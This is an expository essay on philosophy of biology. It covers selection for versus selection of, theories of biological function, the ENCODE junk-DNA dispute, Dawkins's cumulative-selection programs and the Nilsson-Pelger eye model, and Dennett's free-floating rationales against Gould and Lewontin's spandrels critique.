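Some properties can be separated even though they normally occur together. In the toy, the balls with the smallest diameters also have the smallest volumes, because a solid ball's diameter fixes its volume. But a long, thin rod could have the volume of a red ball and still slip through the narrowest holes, so there is no selection for small volume. Similarly, the frog that Goode and Griffiths discuss in connection with function snaps at small dark moving things. These are normally flies, but an experimenter can offer it pellets.

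A ball with a diameter under one centimetre must also have a radius under half a centimetre, and vice versa, so no experiment could vary these two properties separately. Neither can be singled out as the one that gets a ball through a hole. The natural response is that they are one property under two descriptions, in which case there is no choice to make.

Philosophers disagree about whether all such pairs reduce to a single property. If two properties are distinct but neither could possibly occur without the other, Sober's definition does not determine which of them there was selection for. A complete record of every birth and death would not settle the question, because it would fit both descriptions equally well. Predictions would be the same under either description, since the same organisms survive, but the history of selection would not yield one exact statement of what the trait is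 for.

However, there can be selection for two properties at once when they are steps in the same causal chain. Dense fur keeps a bear warm, and warmth keeps it alive, so there can be selection for both dense fur and warmth.

### Why this bear has a warm coat

Selection for warmth explains why warm coats become common among the bears, but Sober argued in 1984 that it does not explain why any particular bear has a warm coat.

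He compared selection with admission to a class. If a school admits only children who read at third-grade level to a room, the rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why Sam can. Sam's own history explains that, such as a grandmother who spent many hours reading with him. A different rule that kept Sam out of the room would not have changed how well he reads.

Unlike selection among schoolchildren, selection among bears also affects which of them are born. *Why you have one trait rather than another* (Helgeson 2012) sets out Sober's argument for this case. If past winters had been mild and selection had favoured thin coats, this could have affected a given warm-coated bear's ancestry only by changing which animals survived and bred. If any of its ancestors had failed to breed, the bear would never have existed. If they had all bred as before, it would have inherited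 the same genes. In neither case would that bear have had genes for a thin coat. Selection can explain why the population contains this warm-coated bear instead of some other, thin-coated one, but the bear's own coat comes from mutation, inheritance and development.

Philosophers call this the Negative View. It is narrower than it sounds because, as Birch (2012) points out in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, it allows selection to explain how an adaptation first arises in a population.

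Nanay (2005), in *Can Cumulative Selection Explain Adaptation?*, objects that Sober overlooks competition for food. Suppose that a mother has a useful trait that her brother lacks, and there is enough food for only one of them. The brother dies, and the mother lives to pass the trait on to her daughter. If he had survived, she would have starved before reproducing. Selection explains his death, which is part of the reason why the daughter has the trait.

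Nanay generalizes this to a population that can never exceed 100. Whenever an animal without the trait dies, the animals with it have a slightly better chance of living long enough to breed. Selection explains the deaths, the deaths help explain why certain parents survived, and the parents' survival helps explain what their offspring inherited. The argument applies only to deaths that selection explains. If a falling brick had killed the brother, his death would still have helped his sister, but selection would not explain it. Selection for one trait also does not explain an unrelated trait that the mother passed on, unless the two tend to occur together.

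*What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson 2013) replies that Nanay does not address Sober's question, which was why the very same individual has one trait rather than another. If the brother had lived and the mother had starved, the daughter would not have existed, so she would not have had a different trait.

Helgeson's 2012 manuscript shows how a chain of good explanations can hide such a slip. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and you pull a lever that sends it towards one worker instead. Pulling the lever explains why one person died rather than five, and the death explains why there was a funeral rather than none. But pulling the lever does not explain why there was a funeral rather than none, since without it there would have been five funerals. The alternative to the one death changes from five deaths in the first explanation to no deaths in the second. In Nanay's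 chain, the alternative to the mother's surviving with the trait changes in the same way. In the step from selection, the alternative is that she dies, but in the step to the daughter, it has to be that she survives without the trait.

Witteveen (2019) argues in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* that anyone who asks why Thom has blue eyes rather than brown assumes that Thom exists, so an answer that begins "If Thom had not existed" does not address the question.

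This reply succeeds, but it makes Sober's claim less startling. Nanay has a good answer to another reasonable question: why is there a daughter with this trait at all? Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, suggests that many of Sober's critics may have had that question in mind, in which case the two sides need not contradict each other.

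Critics who do want to answer Sober's question must say what would make an animal in an alternative history the same individual as an actual animal. This is easy in everyday cases, such as a runner who might have trained harder, because the actual and the possible runner share a life before the training began. But a bear born many generations after the two histories diverged shares no earlier life with any bear in the other history. Sober's defenders usually assume that an organism could not have had different parents. Helgeson argues that Sober's critics also need a theory of identity and have not supplied one.

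Cheng (2025), in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, agrees that Nanay's argument fails against Sober's question but thinks the Negative View has exceptions. Bacteria can acquire genes from bacteria other than their parents. Suppose a bacterium acquired a gene from a bacterium of another species, in which selection had preserved the gene. If selection had eliminated the gene in that species, the first bacterium would still have existed, with the same parents, but without the gene.

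Helgeson set gene transfer aside, and Witteveen's statement of the Negative View covers only selection within the individual's own population, so it does not apply to a gene from another species. But bacteria also pass genes to members of their own species. In those cases, selection in a population can help explain why one of its members has a gene that the same bacterium would otherwise have lacked.

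## What it means for a trait to have a function

When biologists say that the function of the heart is to pump blood, they seem to explain why animals have hearts. They also set a standard, since a heart that pumps weakly is a poor heart. Hearts make a sound too, but nobody thinks that the sound explains why animals have them, and a silent heart that pumped well would have nothing wrong with it. A definition of function should account for both of these differences between pumping and making a sound. Some philosophers define a trait's function by the trait's history, and others by what the trait does now.

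### Wright's formula and the turn to history

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if and only if two conditions hold:

1. Z results from X's being there.
2. X is there because it does Z.

Pumping meets both conditions, but thumping meets only the first. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, judged that much of the work of the next twenty years refined this idea, although several of the researchers denied it.

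Wright's formula needed refining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a man who grips a live electric pole. The current stops him from letting go, so his hand stays on the pole because it lets the current through. By Wright's formula, letting the current through is the function of his grip. Wright later added that the result must be a benefit of some kind. The formula also has trouble with malfunction, because it requires a trait's function to be one of its results, and a heart that cannot pump does not have pumping as a result.

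Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) objected to Wright's use of "because". Wright had denied that "X is there because it does Z" means that earlier things like X did Z. That makes it hard to see how what a heart does now could cause it to be there now. On Millikan's own account, roughly, an item has a function if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function and exists partly because they did.

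Karen Neander defended a similar account in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991). She held that an organ's function is the effect by which organs of that type raised the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, which led selection to favour the genes for them. (Inclusive fitness counts an individual's effects on relatives' reproduction as well as on its own.) Philosophers call this a selected-effects function, and it relies on Sober's notion of selection for a property. Hearts exist today partly because past hearts pumped blood. A heart that has never pumped is still supposed to pump, because it descends from those hearts.

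Some critics pointed out that William Harvey, who described the circulation of the blood in 1628, knew the heart's function without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan replied that she wanted to find out what functions are, as chemists found out that water is H₂O, not to describe what people have in mind when they use the word "function". Neander instead analysed the concept that biologists use, which can include evolutionary theory even if Harvey's did not.

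### What the heart contributes now

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that a thing's function explains why it is there only when someone put it there on purpose. The upright part of a sundial is there because its maker wanted it to cast a shadow. But if a stone fell where it is when a building collapsed, and local people have told the time by its shadow ever since, that use does not explain why the stone is there.

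Cummins did not think that natural selection allows a trait's function to explain why an organism has the trait. Many single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels excess water. He argued that a cell has one because its genes specify it, and that mutations do not arise because they would be useful. Selection can remove bad genetic plans, but it cannot rewrite them. Sober later argued similarly that selection does not explain why a particular bear has a warm coat. Selected-effects theorists can accept most of Cummins's argument, since he allowed that selection may explain why organisms with vacuoles exist, and their theory requires little more.

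For Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. A good explanation of how the circulatory system delivers oxygen includes the heart's capacity to pump, so pumping is a function of the heart relative to that explanation. This kind of function is called a causal-role function, and it doesn't depend on the part's history.

One objection to Cummins's account is that anything a part does contributes to something, so every effect would count as a function. The heart, for example, adds a throb to the noise of the circulation. Cummins answered that such an analysis explains very little, because it explains a noisy system by its noisy parts. An analysis explains more when the parts are simpler than the whole, do different sorts of things from it, and are organized in a complex way. He admitted that this makes having a function a matter of degree.

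Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, object that Cummins must treat a neuron's transmitting signals and its producing heat alike. That is not quite fair, since on his account producing heat is a function only if it helps to explain some capacity worth explaining. Millikan's example of clouds is harder to answer. Clouds have a causal-role function because they produce rain, which helps to explain how the water cycle keeps soil moist, but they have no purpose. She concluded that Cummins had defined what it is to function *as* something, not what it is to have a purpose. Millikan (2021) calls his notion equally legitimate and complains that philosophers still treat it as a rival to the notion of function as purpose.

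### Where the two accounts disagree

Suppose a baby has a malformed heart that cannot pump. Cummins held that a thing must be able to perform its function, so pumping is not this heart's function. Millikan held that pumping is its function and that the heart is failing to perform it. Doctors clearly talk about such hearts as Millikan does. Dong and Piccinini report that Brandon Conley tried to fix Cummins's account in 2023 by proposing that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. But Millikan had already asked how similar a broken thing must be to the working ones. The standard also can't be what usually happens. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, repeats Millikan's example of sperm, whose function is to fertilize eggs although most never do.

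The causal-role account handles new mutations better. Dong and Piccinini imagine a bacterium whose mutation lets it digest a new kind of sugar. The mutation is useful at once, but it has not yet been selected for, so it has no selected-effects function. The drug-resistance mutation in the macaque's virus also had no such function when it first arose. By week 20, when every virus carried it, resisting the drug was its function. Selected-effects theorists can say that the first bacterium was lucky and that functions can appear within a few generations. This is consistent, but a biologist studying the bacterium would probably call the new enzyme functional on the first day.

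In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the word "exaptation" for a useful trait that selection did not originally build for its present use. They suggested that feathers first evolved for insulation and only later helped animals to fly. Fossils of feathered dinosaurs that could not fly support this order of events. Gould and Vrba said that adaptations have functions, whereas exaptations have only effects. On Cummins's account, feathers had a function in flight as soon as they contributed to it, but on the selected-effects account they gained that function once selection began to favour them for flight. Selection also reshaped feathers, and the lopsided vanes of modern flight feathers are adaptations for flying. The gaps in a young mammal's skull, which Darwin discussed, are another exaptation.

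An emu's wings are vestigial remnants of the wings its ancestors used to fly. If any past selection were enough to give a trait a function, the emu's wings would still have the function of flight. Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths therefore proposed that only recent selection counts, including selection that preserves a trait by removing harmful mutations. In 2012 Neander and Alex Rosenberg suggested dividing a trait's line of descent at the points where selection for an effect starts and stops. Both proposals give sensible results, but Capraru thinks a puzzle remains. Ostriches have wings partly because their distant ancestors flew, so flight is still part of the explanation for the wings, although it is no longer their function. A selected-effects theorist may have to accept that a trait's present function explains only part of why it exists.

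Suppose that molecules came together by chance to form an exact duplicate of you. Its heart would pump, and Cummins would give it the same functions as yours. Millikan accepted that nothing in the duplicate would have a function, because it would have no history. She compared it to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. In the real world, she argued, nothing so complex arises without selection, so complex organization is excellent evidence of function, though it is not what gives a thing its function. Many people find it hard to believe that a heart keeping someone alive could have no function. The claim is less strange if "function" here means a purpose, since the duplicate's heart formed by chance and not for any purpose.

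Dong and Piccinini favour a third approach, in which functions are regular contributions to an organism's goals of survival, development, reproduction and helping others. On this account, the new mutation has functions and clouds have none. They justify the list of goals on the grounds that populations must pursue them to continue existing, but this does not explain why these are the organism's goals rather than conditions that its lineage has to meet. Related accounts, which define functions by how parts maintain the organism that contains them, have trouble with parasites. Capraru's example is *Toxoplasma*, which changes the behaviour of infected mice in ways that help it to spread. The change seems to have a function, even though it does nothing to maintain the mouse.

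### How much of the human genome is functional?

In September 2012 the ENCODE project, an international effort to catalogue the working parts of human DNA, reported that about 80% of the genome was functional. Less than 2% of the genome codes for proteins, and many biologists had thought most of the rest was "junk" with no function.

ENCODE's researchers examined 147 cell types for signs of biochemical activity. They looked for DNA that cells copied into RNA, that proteins bound to, or that was packaged in a distinctive way. About 80% of the genome showed at least one of these signs in at least one cell type, and the researchers counted all of it as functional.

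The biologist Dan Graur and colleagues replied in 2013, in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, that a function is an effect for which selection has preserved the DNA. Such selection makes a sequence change more slowly, because carriers of harmful changes leave fewer descendants. Judged by this slower change, less than 10% of the genome appeared to be functional. Graur and colleagues argued that if 80% were functional, at least 70% of the genome would have to keep its function indefinitely with no selection to remove damaging mutations. Other critics pointed out that an onion has about five times as much DNA as a human and presumably does not need it all.

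Both sides could accept the same measurements and still give answers that differed by a factor of eight or more. Graur and colleagues described ENCODE's definition as a causal-role one, but it was looser than Cummins's, so the dispute was not simply between the two philosophical accounts. A protein may bind to a piece of DNA without contributing to anything the cell can do. To find causal-role functions, researchers would have to show what difference the binding makes, for example by deleting the sequence. The share of the genome with a causal-role function could therefore be far below 80%.

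The evolutionary test has limits too. It can miss DNA that has only recently come under selection, and spacers whose length matters but whose sequence does not. Both would have selected-effects functions without showing the slow sequence change that the test looks for. The figure of less than 10% is therefore an estimate from one kind of evidence and does not follow from the selected-effects definition alone.

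### What the frog's detector is for

A leopard frog shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that passes at the right speed and distance. Enough of these things were flies in its ancestors' environment for the habit to be useful. Real frogs also eat other prey, but philosophers usually leave this out of the example. Is the function of the frog's detector to find flies, food or small dark moving things? The answer determines whether the detector has done its job when the frog snaps at a pellet. This is the indeterminacy problem, and it matters most to philosophers who think that what a brain state represents depends on functions.

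*On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga 2011) describes the usual solution, which borrows Sober's distinction. Frogs would not have evolved this detector if the dark dots had been pellets, and they would have evolved a detector for red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. So there was selection for detecting flies. Millikan took this reasoning further and argued that the detector is for finding food, because frogs would have hunted something else if flies had not been food.

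Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths objected in 1995 that the same reasoning would give every detector in nature the function of finding things that increase fitness. If food had not increased fitness, frogs would have looked for whatever did. They concluded that the reasoning misused Sober's distinction, which is meant for competing explanations. The warmth and the weight of a polar bear's coat are competing explanations of why it evolved, but its warmth and its contribution to fitness are not, because the coat increased fitness by being warm.

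They thought that "flies", "food" and "dark moving things" were also descriptions at different levels. A neuroanatomist might say the detector finds dark moving things, and an ecologist might say it finds flies. Both would be right, and the indeterminacy would be real but harmless.

Artiga rejects the argument about levels. Sober's test cannot separate being red from being coloured, because nothing can be red without being coloured. But a coat can be warm without increasing fitness, and something can be a fly without being nutritious. Since one property can be present without the other in these cases, their levels do not prevent the test from applying.

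He nevertheless agrees that the usual solution misuses Sober's distinction. Sober's test is to change one property of a ball and see whether the result would be the same. In the argument about frogs, the flies change and the detector then changes as well. If the detector had stayed the same, the frogs would probably have starved whether the flies had stopped being dark or stopped being nutritious. Both properties caused the frogs' success, so Sober's test, which only separates causes from non-causes, can't be used to choose between them. The solution also makes the detector's present function depend on irrelevant facts, such as whether other prey with the same proteins would have been too fast to catch.

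Artiga seems to be right about the test, and this leaves biologists with a reasonable answer. The detector caught flies by responding to dark moving things, and it fed the frog by catching flies. There can be selection for each of these steps. But that does not settle whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented anything. Artiga points out that letting the answer depend on a scientist's interests would not help either, if the aim was to explain representation without presupposing anyone's mind.

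### Functions without reproduction

The selected-effects functions discussed so far come from reproduction, but learning also preserves some things and eliminates others. The philosopher Justin Garson has argued that selection can consist of differential retention, in which some items last longer than others because of what they do, even if none of them reproduces. In his generalized theory, a trait's function is an activity that helped it reproduce or persist better than other members of its population.

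In newborn mice, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre. Within a few weeks all but one of these connections disappear, and the one that drives the fibre most effectively tends to survive. The surviving connection leaves no offspring, but on Garson's theory it has the function of making the muscle contract, because it survived by doing so. Similarly, if learning to read preserves some connections in a child's brain because they help to recognize letters, then recognizing letters is their function, even if none of the child's ancestors could read.

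The main objection is that this gives functions to too many things. Hard pebbles on a beach last longer than soft ones because they resist the waves, but resisting waves is not the function of their hardness. Garson answers that the items must belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting. The nerve connections qualify because they compete for the same muscle fibre, whereas a hard pebble doesn't usually make its neighbour wear away faster. But hard pebbles can grind down soft ones when they knock together, so Garson needs to say which interactions make a population and why grinding is not one of them. Requiring reproduction would exclude the pebbles, but then the child's brain connections would have no function of their own in reading.

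## Design without a designer in Dawkins and Dennett

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins uses the example of waves sorting pebbles by size on a beach to show that a process without a purpose can produce order. He argues that sorting of this kind could never have produced an eye, and that natural selection could do so only because each round of it builds on the last. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted this account but disagreed with Dawkins about how to describe the results. Dawkins thought that organisms only appear to be designed, whereas Dennett thought that they really are designed, for good reasons that nobody ever had in mind.

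### Sorting once and sorting repeatedly

A sieve sorts its contents only once, as does the toy that Sober used to distinguish selection for smallness from selection of green balls. Dawkins calls this single-step selection. It cannot explain something like haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood. One of the four chains in a haemoglobin molecule has 146 links, and each link could be any of 20 amino acids, so there are about 10^190 possible chains. The chance of getting the right chain by randomly shuffling amino acids is therefore extremely small.

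In cumulative selection, the survivors of one round of sorting leave slightly varied copies, and the next round sorts those. Dawkins compared the two processes with a computer program. The task was to produce METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which is Hamlet's remark about the shape of a cloud. The phrase has 28 characters, and the program could use 27 symbols, the capital letters and a space. A random string therefore matches it with a probability of

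(1/27)^28 ≈ 1 in 10^40

Dawkins estimated that his computer would need about 10^30 years to find the phrase by typing at random. The cumulative version worked as follows:

1. Start with a random string of 28 characters.
2. Copy it many times, with a small chance of error in the copying.
3. Compare each copy with the target phrase and keep the closest one.
4. Copy that one in the same way, and continue until a copy matches the target.

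After 10 generations the string was still gibberish. After 30 it read METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL, after 40 it had one wrong letter, and in generation 43 it was correct. Two more runs from other random strings took 64 and 41 generations. A faster version of the program finished in 11 seconds.

Dawkins does not give the number of copies or the error rate. Suppose that the program makes 200 copies per generation and changes each character with a probability of 5%, picking the replacement at random from the other 26 symbols. When one letter is still wrong, the chance that a particular copy corrects it and leaves the other 27 characters alone is

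(0.05/26) × 0.95^27 ≈ 0.0005

With 200 copies, the chance that at least one completes the phrase is about 9% per generation, so the last letter takes about 11 generations on average. Someone typing at random gains nothing by coming within one letter of the phrase, because the next attempt starts over.

All of this depends on rewarding partial matches. If the program recognized only the complete phrase, copying would be no better than random typing. Likewise, cumulative selection can build a complex organ only if the intermediate forms are improvements when they arise. Dawkins discusses an earlier writer, C. E. Raven, who claimed that cuckoos fail this condition. The mother lays in other birds' nests and the chick throws out the host's young, and Raven thought each habit would be useless without the rest. Dawkins answers that a rudimentary version of such a system is better than none. He doesn't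 work through the cuckoo's case, but cowbirds offer some support. They also lay in other birds' nests, but their chicks usually don't throw out the host's young, so the first habit can be useful without the second.

### Taking out the target

The phrase program is weak as a model of evolution because in every generation it compares the copies with a target phrase that Dawkins supplied at the start. The philosopher Dallas Willard mentions this in *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker* and notes that Dawkins had already admitted it. Dawkins called the program misleading because it selects phrases by their resemblance to "a distant ideal target", whereas evolution has no long-term goal. Real selection depends on survival and reproduction in the present. Any direction a lineage seems in hindsight to have had is a side effect of many generations of short-term success.

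The program therefore shows how much time cumulative selection saves when every small step is an improvement, but it does not show that such steps lead to an eye.

Dawkins next wrote a program with no target. It drew branching figures, which he called biomorphs, from nine numbers that he called genes. One gene might affect the angle of a branch, and another the number of times the branches divided. Each offspring differed from its parent by one unit in a single gene, so there were 18 possible kinds. Dawkins looked at the offspring on the screen and chose one to be the next parent. He had expected only tree-like shapes, but when he noticed a resemblance to insects, he began choosing the most insect-like figures. Within 29 generations of starting from a dot, he had something like an insect, though with eight legs. As he acknowledged, this was artificial selection, like breeding dogs, because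 he chose the parents himself.

A model of the eye that Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger published in 1994 needs neither a target shape nor a breeder. Its only criterion is acuity, meaning how finely the eye can distinguish points in the scene. The model starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment, and then changes in this order:

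1. The patch sinks into a cup. The walls shade some cells from some directions, so the eye begins to register where light is coming from.
2. When the cup is about as deep as it is wide, further deepening helps less than narrowing the opening. The eye comes to work like a pinhole camera.
3. A smaller opening also lets in less light, which limits how far narrowing can help. The transparent material in the opening becomes denser in protein, so that it bends light and starts to act as a lens.
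4. The lens becomes rounder and more powerful until it focuses an image on the light-sensitive cells.

Nilsson and Pelger divided this sequence into 1,829 changes, each of 1% in a length, width or protein density. Together they are equivalent to multiplying a single length by 1.01^1,829, or about 80 million.

To turn steps into generations, they assumed that individuals vary little, with a standard deviation of 1% of the average. They also assumed that half of this variation is heritable, and that selection is weak, so that the parents of the next generation differ from the average by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. The change per generation is then

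0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005

This is 0.005%, and the number of generations is

ln(80 million) / ln(1.00005) ≈ 364,000

If a generation lasts a year, as it does in many small aquatic animals, the eye takes less than half a million years to evolve. Dawkins puts the time available at several hundred million years.

Nilsson and Pelger knew what a camera eye looks like, and they chose the order in which the parts would change. Their model contains no population in which variants arise and compete, so *The Evolution of Complex Organs* corrects writers who call the model a simulation. (Salas Machado, Castellanos and Lahoz-Beltra later simulated the evolution of a simple eye on the same hypothesis in *Eye Evolution Simulation with a Genetic Algorithm*.) Nilsson and Pelger showed that a continuous path leads from the patch to the lens, and that every small change along it improves acuity. A lineage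 could follow that path even though nothing in the lineage refers to the endpoint.

The calculation assumes that light-sensitive cells already exist, that suitable variation never runs out, and that the benefits of sharper vision always outweigh its drawbacks. It covers only the geometry of the eye. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* reports that preliminary analyses support the original estimate, but that a more exact one would have to include the nerve circuits that vision needs. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, there would still have been enough time for the eye to evolve.

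### Reading Mother Nature's mind

Dennett's account of design starts from how people predict what things will do. If you are playing chess against a computer, you could in principle predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. You could also read its program and assume that the machine runs it correctly, which is the design stance. In practice you are more likely to assume that the computer wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, so you expect it to move the queen. This is the intentional stance, in which you treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

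Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, defends two constraints on this practice: an interpreter must assume that the agent is rational, and must not attribute more thought to it than its behaviour calls for. He applies the stance even to the coin detector in a vending machine. Nothing in the mechanism determines whether refusing a particular coin is an error. People call it one because of what they want the machine to do.

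In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), Dennett takes the same stance towards natural selection, which he calls Mother Nature. We cannot ask natural selection what it had in mind, as we could ask a machine's designers, but we can ask what good reason there might be for a trait. His example is a bird that lays four eggs. A biologist who assumes that four is better than three or five will calculate how much food there is and how many chicks survive. If, for instance, each chick has an 80% chance of surviving in a brood of three, 70% in a brood of four and 50% in a brood of five, the parents can expect 2.4, 2.8 and 2.5 surviving chicks respectively, so four eggs are best.

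If birds with these survival rates laid only three eggs, the biologist would suspect that the calculation had left something out. Perhaps parents that raise four chicks are less likely to live until the next spring. Someone could test this new claim by adding an egg to some nests and counting the parents that return.

Dennett calls a reason of this kind a free-floating rationale. It explains why a trait is beneficial, but no mind, including the organism's, ever represented it. In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, first published in 1983, he considered birds that lure predators away from the nest by pretending to be injured. He asked who had recognized the rationale for this trick, if the bird and its ancestors had not. He answered that Mother Nature had, by which he meant that nobody had.

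In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), Dennett compares the food sieve of a caddis fly larva, an insect that lives in streams, with a lobster trap. The two have similar features for similar reasons. The reasons for the trap's features appear in a patent application, and people who make traps understand most of them, but the reasons for the sieve's features are not represented anywhere, either in the larva's brain or in the process of selection. Dennett thinks such reasons are no more mysterious than an asteroid's centre of gravity, which exists whether or not anyone has calculated where it is.

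The caddis larva also illustrates what Dennett calls competence without comprehension. The title of his 2009 article comes from Robert MacKenzie, who complained in 1868 that Darwin had inverted good reasoning by implying that one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks Darwin discovered exactly this, and that Alan Turing later made a parallel discovery about arithmetic. In Turing's day a "computer" was usually a person, often with a degree in mathematics. Turing showed that a machine could do the same calculations by following simple rules, without knowing what arithmetic is.

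### What the cuckoo chick needs to know

A common cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, while still naked and blind, the chick works an egg onto its back, braces its legs against the side of the nest and heaves the egg over the rim. It repeats this until it is alone. Dennett says the rationale is unmistakable, since the chick gets more food this way, but the chick "has no Need to Know" it. This description combines separate claims about the benefit, past selection and the chick's own control mechanism.

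A cuckoo benefits from not having to share because it grows up better fed. Biologists could check this by putting the host's chicks back in the nest and weighing the cuckoo as it grows.

The historical claim is that ejecting eggs became common because ancestral chicks that did so got more food and left more descendants. A present benefit is evidence for this but does not prove it. Ejection might first have spread for another reason, such as the extra warmth a chick gets when its foster parent has nothing else to sit on. More food would then have been a later advantage. Comparing cuckoo species that eject eggs with those that do not might help to decide between these explanations.

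Neither of these claims describes what goes on inside the chick. Since it cannot see, touch presumably guides it, and it may push up and out whatever presses against its back. An experimenter could offer it a wooden ball, and if the chick threw that out too, it would not be responding specifically to rivals. The experimenter could also feed the chick until it was full. If it ejected eggs in order to get food, it should then become less eager to do so, but if it followed a routine set off by touch, it should carry on as before.

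Even a more sophisticated chick might not represent the rationale. It might have an internal state that represents an empty nest, and keep working until the nest matched it. Its goal would then be an empty nest, not more food, let alone descendants. Dennett's free-floating rationale would stay the same in all these cases, because it concerns the behavior's benefit and history.

Dennett thinks an animal may partly understand what it is doing. He says people tend to credit clever animals with too much comprehension and then, in reaction, with too little, partly because everyday language has no words for beliefs that an animal only half has. His rule is not to invoke comprehension where something simpler explains the competence. The rule seems sensible, but it applies to explanations of what the animal does now. A biologist cannot work out how simple the mechanism is just from knowing why selection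 favoured the behaviour.

### Spandrels and untested stories

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin thought biologists were much too ready to supply rationales for traits. Their 1979 paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, begins with St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where domes rest on rounded arches and a tapering triangular surface is left wherever two arches meet at a right angle. Gould and Lewontin called these surfaces spandrels. They said that spandrels are a necessary by-product of putting a dome on rounded arches, and that the artists made use of them. The mosaics fit the spandrels so well that a visitor might think the architects had wanted triangles to decorate. Biologists now use the word for a trait that arose as a by-product of others, even if it later acquired a use.

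The other half of the title refers to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that noses exist to support spectacles. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divide an organism into traits, think of a benefit for each, and treat a plausible story as an established one. If the story fails, they think of another benefit. They seldom ask whether the trait might instead come from genetic drift, from the way bodies grow, or from selection on something else.

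One of their examples was David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs appeared and twice afterwards. The returning males were aggressive towards the model the first time and much less so later. Barash inferred that they were guarding against rivals who might father the chicks, a danger that passes once the female has laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have learned that the model was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing the model to other males for the first time after laying. Other researchers tried a similar experiment with eastern bluebirds and found no sign of the behaviour he had described.

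Dennett agreed that inventing a plausible story does not show that it is true. He argued that a good story has further implications, and that biologists learn most when one of these turns out to be false. The bluebird example supports both Dennett and his opponents. Barash had too little evidence for his hypothesis, but it was specific enough for others to test, and it did badly in those tests.

Dennett compares biologists with archaeologists who reverse-engineer unfamiliar objects, working out from the finished thing what it was for. One example is the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. Calculations from the gears show that it would have been an accurate model of the heavens by the astronomy of the time, so it almost certainly was one. Another is the cerce, a wooden device that medieval builders used when they made cathedral vaults. The architectural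 historian Eugène Viollet-le-Duc thought that it supported the stones. John Fitchen argued that it would have been too weak when extended, and that using it this way would have left irregularities that the vaults do not have. He concluded that it was an adjustable template. In both cases, researchers tested a hypothesis about the object's purpose by asking how well it would have done the job.

The objection is harder to answer when a prediction fails and the biologist adds a new factor to save the idea that the trait is well designed. A biologist who always does this will never conclude that a trait is a by-product. Dennett says he assumes good design because interpretation requires it, not because he thinks evolution has produced the best of all possible worlds. This is a fair defence if the new factor brings predictions of its own, as the extra risk to parents that raise a fourth chick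 does. If a trait has no benefit, however, each new explanation will fail, and the method has no rule for when to stop looking for another.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett argues that a competent engineer would also ask how a thing was built. The decorative-looking ribs of many Gothic vaults stiffened the wooden scaffolding while masons filled in the stone between the ribs. Some passages inside the walls lead nowhere and were probably there to let air reach the mortar, which could take years to cure. A historian who studied only the finished cathedral would miss these functions. An organism is more tightly constrained than a cathedral because it has to stay alive throughout its own construction.

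Dennett also replied that the builders of St Mark's could have supported the domes in other ways, so the triangles were not inevitable. He may be right about the architecture, but by-products in biology do not depend on it. Blood is red because of the chemistry of haemoglobin, and as far as anyone knows there was no selection for redness. Dennett needs this distinction himself. He says that anyone who thinks eyes are for seeing is committed to selection for seeing, in Sober's sense. (Fodor's argument that there are no such facts would therefore count against free-floating rationales too.)

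### Where the comparison with artefacts fails

The philosopher Tim Lewens examined the comparison between organisms and artefacts in *Organisms and Artifacts* (2004). He found the analogy illuminating but thought that design thinking had pitfalls. One difficulty is that engineers usually know what problem they are solving before they have a solution. The designer of a lobster trap can decide in advance that it must hold lobsters, resist salt water and be cheap to make. No one set such requirements for the caddis larva's ancestors. Lewontin argued that an organism's problems depend partly on how it already lives. A larva that scraped algae off stones, for example, would not need to filter food from the water.

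Intentions also give an artefact's parts functions from the start. The entrance of the first lobster trap had the function of letting lobsters in even if the trap never caught one, whereas a new mutation has no selected-effects function.

Dennett also contrasts selection with an engineer, who can adjust a fairly good machine by bending one part and moving another. Selection cannot repair a design and can only discard it in favour of a slightly different one. Dennett therefore sides with Sober on why a particular individual has its traits, and compares the case with ordering a green car. When you collect it, the useful question is why this green car is at the dealer's, not why this car is green.

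The other difference is that engineers have foresight. They worry about side effects, so they try to give each part a single job and keep it from interfering with other parts. Selection does not anticipate side effects. Most variants with harmful ones die out, but occasionally an interaction is useful, and a part ends up with several functions. This is rare enough in machines that Dennett was delighted by a portable printer that stored its batteries inside the roller. It is common in organisms, and it makes reverse engineering harder, since some of the most conspicuous effects may be by-products of several functions at once.

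### Do reasons need a mind?

A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books objected that evolution is an impersonal process and so does not really design anything. On this view, a reason has to be somebody's reason, so a trap-maker has a reason for the shape of a trap's entrance, but a larva's sieve has only causes and effects.

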